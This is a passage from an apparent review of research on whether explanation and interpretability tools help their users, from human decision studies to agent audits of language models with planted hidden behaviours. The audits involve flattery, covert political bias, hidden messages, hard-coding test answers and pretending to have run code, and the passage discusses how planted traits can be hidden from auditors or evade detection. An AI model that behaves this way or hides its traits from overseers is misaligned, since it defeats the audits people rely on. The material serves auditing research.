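Many experiments with people measure simulatability by asking them to predict the model's output. This is harder to test than it sounds. A LIME explanation, for example, comes with the model's predicted probability, so participants who see the explanation of an input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids this problem:

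1. Participants studied 16 inputs along with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the first 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not do well by guessing the correct label. In a second, *counterfactual* version of the test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an altered copy of the input. They predicted the model's output for the copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

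Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics took 39 of these tests and gave 2,166 answers. Some worked on short film reviews, which a model had classified as positive or negative. Others worked on personal records, from which a model had predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows by how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw explanations. The left two columns and the right two columns group the same answers in different ways.

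| Method | Film reviews | Income records | First version | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a similar training example) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (small edits that flip the prediction) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

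The only statistically reliable changes are LIME's on income records and the prototype method's in the counterfactual version. Even these may not be real effects, since we would expect about one of the table's 20 comparisons to look reliable by chance. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain. But the margins of error were around nine or ten points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge.

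One film review shows how a true explanation can fail to help a user. The model called the review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that prediction. An altered copy had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", and the model called it negative. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave participants no help with the copy.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear gain. On film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. An author who only asks people whether they like an explanation may therefore learn nothing about whether it helps them.

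### When a simplified task misleads

People rarely need to predict a model's output in real life. They usually have a decision to make, and can ignore the explanation if it seems like too much work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two situations using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

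In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 percent of the time with either type of explanation, and 62 percent of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content for themselves. Of those who saw both types, 63 percent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, even though when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48 percent of the time with ingredients, compared with 63 percent with similar meals.

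The reversal was more in people's preferences than in their performance. Averaged over all the meals, people did about equally well with either type of explanation in both experiments, so the prediction task was not misleading about overall accuracy. But it did not reveal the difference between the two types when the AI made a mistake, which is when a person most needs an explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that explanations helped. People were right 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent with its recommendation, and 74 percent with the recommendation and an explanation. The six-point gain from explanations is less certain than it looks, because only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and the statistical test treated each person's 24 answers as if they came from different people. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments and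 got the same main results. But even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have done alone.

In a smaller follow-up, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred similar meals, as participants in the prediction task had. Talking through their reasoning probably made them pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have skimmed, which may explain why the tasks gave different results.

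### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Two experiments tested explanations on professionals doing their own job. An online retailer uses a model to score each order for its risk of fraud, and human analysts review the uncertain cases. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three of these analysts review orders first with only the order's details, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation too. Amarasinghe and colleagues then ran a more realistic version with the same analysts.

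| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Revenue lost, 2022 (%) | Seconds per order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 83.2 | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 81.9 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| With random explanations | – | 82.7 | 9.0 | 56.3 |
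| With irrelevant explanations | – | 81.2 | 9.7 | 62.2 |

Whether explanations helped in the 2021 results depends on the comparison. Explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points compared with the score alone, though these gains were not statistically reliable. But every explanation lowered accuracy compared with no model at all. Jesus and colleagues report both comparisons, but an author promoting a method could have run only the first.

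In the 2021 study, half of the orders were fraudulent, which made accuracy easy to interpret, but analysts normally see much less fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate of 15 percent, showed 500 orders in each condition, and let analysts pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague. At that rate, someone who approved every order would be 85 percent accurate, which is better than any row in the table, but the retailer would bear the loss from every fraudulent order. Their main measure was therefore the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. Under the weights they chose, approving a fraudulent order for $100 costs $300, and blocking a legitimate one costs $80.

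On this measure, none of the explanations did reliably better than the score alone, and taken together they slowed the analysts down. Random explanations did about as well as real ones. The analysts noticed that the random and irrelevant explanations were poor and said they felt less confident when they saw them, but they made no worse decisions. With LIME, the analysts were sure of their decision 36 percent of the time, against 24 percent with the score alone, although losses with LIME were the highest in the table.

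These results come from three analysts, who worked through the conditions in a fixed order. The explanations came after the score, so practice should have favoured them and can't account for the slower decisions, but the analysts may have needed time to get used to something new on the screen. With 500 orders per condition, the study had a good chance of detecting a gain in accuracy only if it was about seven points or more, so it rules out a large benefit in this job but not a small one. In interviews, the analysts said that the explanations directed their attention to parts of an order, but that they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with their own past decisions.

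### What newer studies add

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that whether a good score means that a user is helped depends heavily on what the user already knows. It reanalyses two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people to classify text. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deception, but they made little difference when it was to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

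The reanalysis found that in the sentiment task, an explanation could add very little to what a person and the prediction already provide. If a review contains the word "awful", the reader has already seen it, so a heatmap that highlights it adds nothing, even if it is perfectly faithful. Most people are much worse at spotting a deceptive text, so an explanation could add more there. A faithfulness metric can't detect this difference because it compares the explanation only with the model, not with what the user knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanations that supply what they lack.

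A more convincing explanation may not help the user more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 participants made more accurate decisions than the AI when they saw only its predictions. A similar share did so with neutral explanations written by a language model, and a smaller share with persuasive ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows the prediction and the explanation in separate stages to isolate the effect of each, and concludes that the best form of support depends on the task.

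Researchers now apply simulatability tests to explanations that language models write about themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after reading its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares such explanations with feature attributions put into words. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a 2025 study found that explanations helped more on tasks that require a skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

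### When the user is an AI agent

An AI agent can repeat a task thousands of times, so researchers can compare many more tools than they could with people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model flatters every user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. An investigator agent has to find out what is unusual about each model, as the human teams did in Anthropic's auditing game.

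The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it gets one more tool. After a fixed amount of work it submits ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Each configuration has 896 runs, with 16 attempts per model.

| Configuration | Runs in which the agent succeeded (%) |
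|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| The model writes the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Chosen opening words for the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9 |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3 |

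The three best tools use only prompts. In each, the helper model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Without that help, the same tools were no better than chat.

Five tools, including SAEs and Activation Oracles, read or alter the model's internals, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On one of four groups of models, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on a second group, and lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the other two. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the groups, though they helped with particular behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which had pointed to concepts such as governance and criticism of government. The agent succeeded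 in 14 of 16 runs with Activation Oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompt-only tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 of the models, using quick standalone tests of whether a tool's output contained information about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and trace it to three causes.

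Agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text continuation, the agent never tried it. When an agent could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

Tools can also distract the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped it notice models that defer to mistaken users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Altering the activations to promote honesty was worse, because the models then confessed to faults they didn't have.

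The last cause is that agents may have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE found concepts related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more and more excited as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

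People can fail for the same reasons. The fraud analysts could ignore an explanation or spend time on it without learning anything, and a standalone score would not have revealed either problem. A more capable agent might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, so the ranking depends on the agent as well as the tools. The scoring is also lenient about false alarms. An agent succeeds with one right guess and nine wrong ones, but a safety team would have to investigate all ten.

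### When the user is an engineer

An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour may not need to understand the model first. Steering a language model means making its output reflect a chosen concept. The engineer could do this by finding an SAE direction for the concept and strengthening it, or by asking for the concept in the prompt. Orgad and colleagues report that simpler methods such as prompting often won on the AxBench benchmark (2025). A direction's description can correctly predict when the direction is active, and so score well on automated interpretation, even if strengthening the direction is a clumsy way to control the model.

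Google DeepMind's negative results for SAEs from 2025 are similar, since the team could not tell from better reconstruction scores whether SAEs would beat simpler methods on practical tasks. The scores could still help an engineer who has a good reason to use an SAE choose between two of them, but showing this would take a separate test in which SAEs with better and worse reconstruction do the same practical task.

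Explanations have also helped engineers and other experts. Orgad and colleagues describe influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model. Researchers have used them to find mislabelled examples and improve a model's accuracy. In a 2025 robotics study, researchers used them to identify harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33 percent of the original training data. Another team extracted new concepts from a chess program and taught them to human players.

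In each case, the explanation gave users something they would have struggled to get otherwise. Nobody can read a whole training set and guess which examples do damage, and the chess players could not simply query the program for what it had learned. But Orgad and colleagues chose these cases as examples of success, and they say such successes are a relatively small fraction of the literature.

### How to find out whether metrics predict uplift

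The obvious way to validate a metric is to measure uplift for the explanations it scores and check whether the two agree. Researchers rarely do this. The reporting card that Gipiškis and Kurasova propose for new metrics includes how well a metric correlates with related metrics, but not whether users make better decisions with higher-scoring explanations.

For the fraud task, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) scored the same three methods by how well their explanations matched the features that analysts consider important. On fraudulent orders, TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, SHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05. LIME also had the highest losses when real analysts used it, but this is weak evidence that a better score means more help for users. Two unrelated rankings of three methods will put the same one last a third of the time, and the differences in the analysts' losses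 were not reliable.

A convincing study would need more methods. With ten, the rank correlation between a metric and uplift would have to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance. All ten should explain the same model's outputs on the same inputs, and users should also do the task with the prediction alone and with random explanations. To detect a difference of five points when users are right about 70 percent of the time, each condition needs roughly 1,300 decisions, and more if each person makes many of them. The ten methods and two comparison conditions would then take about 16,000 decisions, or around 270 hours at a minute each. That is a lot for one team but modest for a field that publishes thousands of papers. Researchers would have to repeat the study for other purposes, since a metric that predicts uplift for fraud analysts might not do so for students.

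Software could make this cheaper by standing in for the users, but testers would need to validate the substitute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first one's outputs with the help of explanations, and uses the second model's success to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. It cites a positive correlation with people's evaluations of usefulness as justification. If those evaluations are only ratings, Hase and Bansal's results are a reason for caution. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models used in this way can make their predictions without using the explanations. A simulator that predicts 90 percent of outputs from the input alone will score well with any explanation, so testers should always run it without explanations too. AuditBench could provide an easy first trial,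 because researchers can compare each tool's standalone score with how much it helps the agent for each behaviour.

Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret because the methods also differ in length, layout and how familiar they are to users. Researchers could avoid this problem by degrading one method's explanations in steps, for instance by shuffling a quarter, half or all of the importance scores among the features. The explanations would look the same but become less faithful. If users' decisions got steadily worse, faithfulness would matter for that task, and the researchers could estimate how much the metric must improve to raise users' accuracy by one point. If the decisions stayed the same even when all the scores were shuffled, a better faithfulness score would not help those users.

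## Whether results on planted behaviours hold for natural ones

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a language model know what an explanation should find, but the planting may also make the behaviour easier to find. Suppose a company's chatbot tends to recommend Italian food because its broad training set happened to lean that way. To imitate this, a researcher takes a finished chatbot and trains it further only on conversations about Italian food. Both models recommend Italian food, but the second may also show faint traces of Italy in conversations about unrelated subjects, such as tax law. A tool that detects these traces will do well on the researcher's model but could still fail on the company's.

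Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, gave an early warning that results on planted behaviours might not hold for natural ones. Most planted behaviours come from narrow finetuning, which is further training on one very specific type of data. Cloud and Slocum point out that such training leaves most of the model's other behaviour unconstrained, so strange side effects can appear. They think these models can still be useful, because a future model that schemes might also show signs of it in unrelated conversations, and a planted behaviour that did the same would then be a fair imitation.

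### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong the side effects can be. Their method needs both the planted model and the original it came from:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts and record the activations in a middle layer.
2. At each position, subtract the original's activations from the planted model's and average the result over all the texts. Call this average difference δ.
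3. Translate δ into the words it most resembles, or add a multiple of δ to the planted model's activations while it answers an unrelated question.

One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they added δ and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a method for baking cakes. The random texts had nothing to do with cakes, so the model must have been representing something about baking nearly all the time.

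Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained to do. The agent could also send five prompts to the two models. It identified the general topic or aim for 91 percent of the models, and for 82 percent without sending any prompts. An agent that had only prompts, and could send 50, identified it for 39 percent. Even with δ, the agent got most of the details right for only 30 percent of the models.

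The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its error by making cake-related words more probable in any context. When Minder and colleagues removed the δ component from three models with planted behaviours, all three got worse at predicting the planted data, but two got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

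Mixing unrelated text into the planted data weakened the traces considerably, even when that text made up only one part in eleven of the mix. With equal amounts of both, the agent generally failed. However, some of the models also learned the false facts less well at that ratio, so the agent may have struggled partly because the behaviour was weaker.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

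To find out how much audit results depend on the way a behaviour was planted, researchers have to keep the strength of the behaviour constant. Sheshadri and colleagues found AuditBench models trained on invented documents easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, but they did not match the two groups on how often the models showed the behaviour.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did match it in *The Model Organism Lottery*. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless habits in two small models of about a billion parameters: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. Three of the methods add training at the end, on demonstrations, invented documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, and three more do the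 same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, *integrated* training, is meant to be more realistic. It works the habit into the answer pairs that the developer of one of the models used in its original training.

Including extra runs to test the effects of data and chance, this made 61 models. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often, usually to within six percentage points. They also made 96 *distilled* models, each by training a clean model on the answers of a model that already had the habit.

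They then tried four tools, including activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator identified the habit from the oracles' answers.

| How the model got its habit | Habit identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1 |
| Integrated training only | 10.8 |
| Distillation, average | 16.3 |
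| Distillation from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Distillation from a model trained on invented documents | 21.7 |
| Distillation from a model trained on answer pairs | 5.6 |

The inventor of a tool could report a success rate of 41 percent or 6 percent depending on how the test models were trained, even though the models behave much the same. The ranking of the training methods also changed between habits, between tools and between the two base models, so researchers can't simply correct for the method. Chance in the training seems to matter less, since the scores barely changed when Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in a different order.

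They could not confirm that mixing in unrelated data reliably hides a habit. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the mixing substantially lowered the success rate in two, substantially raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they had matched the strength of the habit, which may explain some of the disagreement.

A model that is harder to interpret isn't necessarily more realistic. Integrated training resembles the way a model might pick up a habit by accident. Distillation takes little compute and produces models that are hard to interpret, but nobody has shown that a distilled habit resembles a natural one internally. The models were also tiny, and a taste for Italian food is very different from deception. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in several ways and reporting how often each model shows its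 habit.

### Whether the models behave as described

The model also has to show the planted behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to try a new auditing method on AuditBench and first checked 13 of its models against two criteria fixed in advance. On prompts that should trigger the behaviour, the model had to show it more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than Qwen3-14B, the model it was made from, with the lower end of the margin of error for the difference above 20 percentage points.

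Seven models passed. They included the one that is sceptical of AI regulation and the one that invents citations. The six that failed were supposed to:

- flatter users
- defer to users who are wrong
- promote themselves
- favour Russia's interests
- design reward functions that an AI could cheat
- hide messages about AI welfare in the data they write

If a model rarely does what its label describes, a tool that finds nothing unusual may be right, but the benchmark will count this as a failure. The check doesn't show that the six behaviours are missing. Kane and colleagues wrote strict criteria because they needed clear-cut cases, and a subtle bias towards Russia could be real without appearing in half of the answers. A model could also fail the check because ordinary models do the same thing, which is plausible for flattery. The result is still a good reason to publish each model's measured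 rate alongside its label.

### A test that uses natural behaviours

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, planted nothing. (Karvonen also led the work on SAEBench.) They looked for odd things that ordinary models already do, and used experiments to establish what caused them. One example comes from Google's Gemma-3-27B, which they asked to explain a script containing this function:

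randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, typically treating max as the upper limit.

An automated pipeline found this mistake and investigated it in four steps:

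1. *Sample.* The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. *Screen.* An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers, flags surprising behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether any given answer shows it.
3. *Investigate.* The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the same yes-or-no question.
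4. *Verify.* A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The parameter names seem to have misled Gemma. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error fell to 1 answer in 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57 percent of answers. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference (the error appeared in 93 percent of answers), and adding a comment stating what each parameter does only reduced the error to 73 percent.

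Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because the investigator's explanation could be incomplete or partly wrong. Each investigation supplies up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. They discard claims in between so that random variation in the answers rarely decides a label. The claim about renaming is true, because the rate fell by 83 points. A claim about removing the rest of the script would be false. False claims are usually plausible, because each began as an idea the investigator thought worth testing.

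A second AI, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the comparison conditions, it can also consult one tool up to five times. The tools are activation oracles, SAEs, and the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), Anthropic's tool for describing activations in words. All three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, though not in every case. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the table shows the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

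| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's predictions, and two clearly made Gemini's worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. It also held when Karvonen and colleagues put back the claims they had filtered out as vague, confounded or hard to reproduce.

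### Why the tools did not help

The tools changed Opus's prediction on roughly one claim in ten, usually towards "this edit won't matter". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on the true claims but rose from 74 to 81 percent on the false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the correct answer.

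The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but not that this part caused the behaviour. The NLA's output stated the causal link for 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were more common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation.

This suggests why planted behaviours are easier to investigate. To find a planted secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. The parameter names that misled Gemma were in the prompt along with dozens of other details, so the difficulty was knowing which detail mattered.

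A reader of the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* raised another possibility, that some behaviours are simple habits from the training data, with little internal processing for a tool to detect. For instance, when Qwen3-8B had to choose shows from a list for a story, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 answers when the show came first and in 4 of 30 when it came last. Its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame. If lists in the training data tend to start with the best item, the model may never represent anything like "I am choosing this because it is first".

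### Authors who tested their own tools

All four researchers behind this test had worked on activation oracles, and three had worked on the NLA, so they chose the test themselves and their own tools failed it. This makes the result more convincing, because outsiders who got the same result could be accused of using the tools badly. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of consultations and the amount of output, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better prompts and settings, but none of this produced an uplift.

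We can't tell from one such paper how often authors give their own tools a fair chance to fail, and these authors also had other results to report. They trained two models on tens of thousands of claims about the models' own behaviour, and both became much better at predicting the effects of edits, including for types of prompt not in the training data. On the filtered claims, the trained models roughly matched Opus reading the same conversations but did not clearly beat it. A different model trained on the same claims did equally well, so the skill doesn't seem to depend on a model having special access to its own internals. Training the models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled strong predictors.

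### What the result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to answer their questions, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. The test stands in for cases where that is impossible. They also had to stop the predictor from altering the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. This restriction excludes methods such as steering and means nobody knows how high a score is possible without intervening. All three tools read activations, so the result may not extend to methods that trace how a model's parts combine.

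The most important uses of these tools have no known answer to check against. For instance, Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, which are its reports on new models, to judge whether a model behaved well only because it silently suspected a test. Samuel Marks, one of the authors, writes in a comment on the forum post that the experiment was fair and made him less confident in the tools, but that it didn't test them where he had expected them to be most useful. He has more hope for cases where studying a model's answers can't settle the question. For example, it is very hard to stage a convincing situation in which a model could kill someone.

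That distinction is reasonable, but it means the best case for the tools comes from uses where it is hard to show that they are wrong. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues argue that many claims in system cards depend on an unstated prediction. If a tool indicates that a model thought its workaround for a restriction was legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it thought otherwise. They recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better. They also note that most of these case studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone, so it is hard to tell what the tool contributed.

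The comparison with the conversation alone may slightly understate how much the tools help, because Opus 4.8 is far more capable than Gemma and may understand Gemma's mistakes unusually well. An investigator no more capable than the model it studies might benefit more from the tools.

### Suggesting causes and checking them

Defenders of these tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. On this view, Karvonen and colleagues tested the wrong skill, because they gave the predictor a hypothesis and asked whether it was true.

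Karvonen and colleagues answer with the four case studies in the paper that introduced the NLA. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two models that predate the NLA paper and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for each model in every case, and usually in all 10.

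If an AI can produce the right idea from a description, the scarce skill is recognising it among the wrong ones. But the evidence comes from only four cases, and the people who described them knew the answers, so their wording may have contained hints. Authors also tend to publish cases that make sense in hindsight, which are probably easier to guess.

Somebody also has to notice a behaviour before they can describe it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that a tool could help by scanning many conversations for surprising readings, or by suggesting what is odd about a model with a planted behaviour. Their argument is therefore convincing for explaining known behaviours but doesn't cover discovering unknown ones. But much of the evidence that tools help with discovery comes from planted behaviours, which traces of the training can reveal.

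### What would settle the matter

The tests with planted and natural behaviours also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the investigator has to find out what is unusual about a model. Karvonen and colleagues' predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge whether an edit would change it. The tools may have failed because natural behaviours leave no traces, or because judging the effect of an edit is harder for them, whether the behaviour is planted or natural.

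Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying the same behaviour in both natural and planted forms. Gemma-3-27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of a conversation, while Qwen3-32B does not. Researchers could plant this tendency in Qwen by several methods, including distillation, until it appears as often as in Gemma. Investigators would then answer both questions about every model with a tool, without one, and with the tool's output from an unrelated conversation as a control. The study should also include some behaviours that are natural in Qwen and planted in Gemma, so that differences between the two models don't explain the result.

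If a tool helped only with the planted versions, its earlier successes probably depended on traces. If it helped people discover both versions but not predict edits for either, auditing games would be a fair test of discovery but would provide little evidence about causes. The study would need dozens of behaviours, but natural ones are cheap to find. Each investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about two dollars in fees. Training the oracles and NLAs for each model would probably cost more.

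Kane and colleagues showed that a method's success on planted behaviours can carry over to natural ones. They briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour faster. The method worked on all seven AuditBench models that had passed their check. They then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. With 5 percent of the weights free to change, the model reached 64 percent of the score that full training gave for this behaviour, and zero for two behaviours that a large search had not found in it. The method detects a behaviour without explaining it and needs examples of what to look for, and its false alarm rate is unknown.

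No such study can directly check a claim that a model silently suspected a test. Researchers could start with milder situations, where they can build one convincingly real version and one that looks staged. If a tool's readings of suspicion predicted better than a reader of the conversations could which models would behave differently in the two versions, that would be some reason to trust the tool in situations where nobody can build the realistic version.

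## What a test needs to show that an explanation serves a purpose

Suppose a team claims that its explanation method helps engineers find faults in a bank's loan model. To support this claim, the team needs a test that would probably come out differently if the claim were false. Such a test requires nine things: a named user with a decision to make, a stated thing to explain, a measured outcome, a group without explanations, a random control, the best low-effort alternative, settings fixed in advance, fresh cases, and testers with no stake in the result. Leaving out any one of them allows a particular false conclusion.

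### Stating the claim

The named user might be an engineer at the bank who knows the data but did not build the model, and has an hour to decide which column to repair. A team that names only "engineers" as its users can test the method on its own colleagues and wrongly conclude that it will help the bank's staff. Users also differ in what they need from an explanation. Orgad and colleagues' checklist starts with a goal and an audience. They match developers with analyses of individual training examples, and auditors with summaries of the whole system.

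The team also has to say what it is explaining. The engineer wants to know why the model rejects certain applicants, not why certain applicants fail to repay. A method may correctly report that the model relies on postcode even if postcode has nothing to do with repayment. An engineer who mistakes this for a fact about borrowers will conclude that the model is working well and leave the fault in place.

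The team could record whether the engineer names the faulty column within the hour. If it only asked engineers how useful they found the explanation, it might mistake a method they like for one that helps them. It should also count mistakes, because an engineer who changes five columns when only one was faulty has found the fault but may have done more harm than good.

### The value of an explanation in a decision

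*Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, combines these pieces using decision theory. A decision problem consists of the possible states of the world, the probability of each, the actions open to the user, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a when the true state is s. The value of an explanation is then

value = E[u(a, s) with the explanation] − E[u(a, s) without it]

where E is the average over users and cases. Users see the same case and the same prediction in both conditions. If the payoff is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is simply the gain in accuracy. Other payoffs allow some mistakes to cost more than others.

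One of their examples is a doctor who has to decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease has a payoff of 1, a needless biopsy has a payoff of 0, and no biopsy has a payoff of 0.5. To see how the calculation works, suppose that half of the patients have a shadow on their scan. Of these, 70 percent are ill, compared with 10 percent of the rest. With these invented numbers, three doctors would do as follows:

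- A doctor who ignores the scans does best by never ordering a biopsy, for an average payoff of 0.50.
- A perfect doctor orders a biopsy for every patient with a shadow and gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60.
- A hurried doctor overlooks 40 percent of the shadows and gets 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56.

A heatmap that marks every shadow raises the hurried doctor's payoff by 0.04, to 0.60, but doesn't help the perfect doctor, who had already seen every shadow.

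Guo and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They treat an explanation z as something computed from the case x and the model's prediction ŷ:

z = g(x, ŷ)

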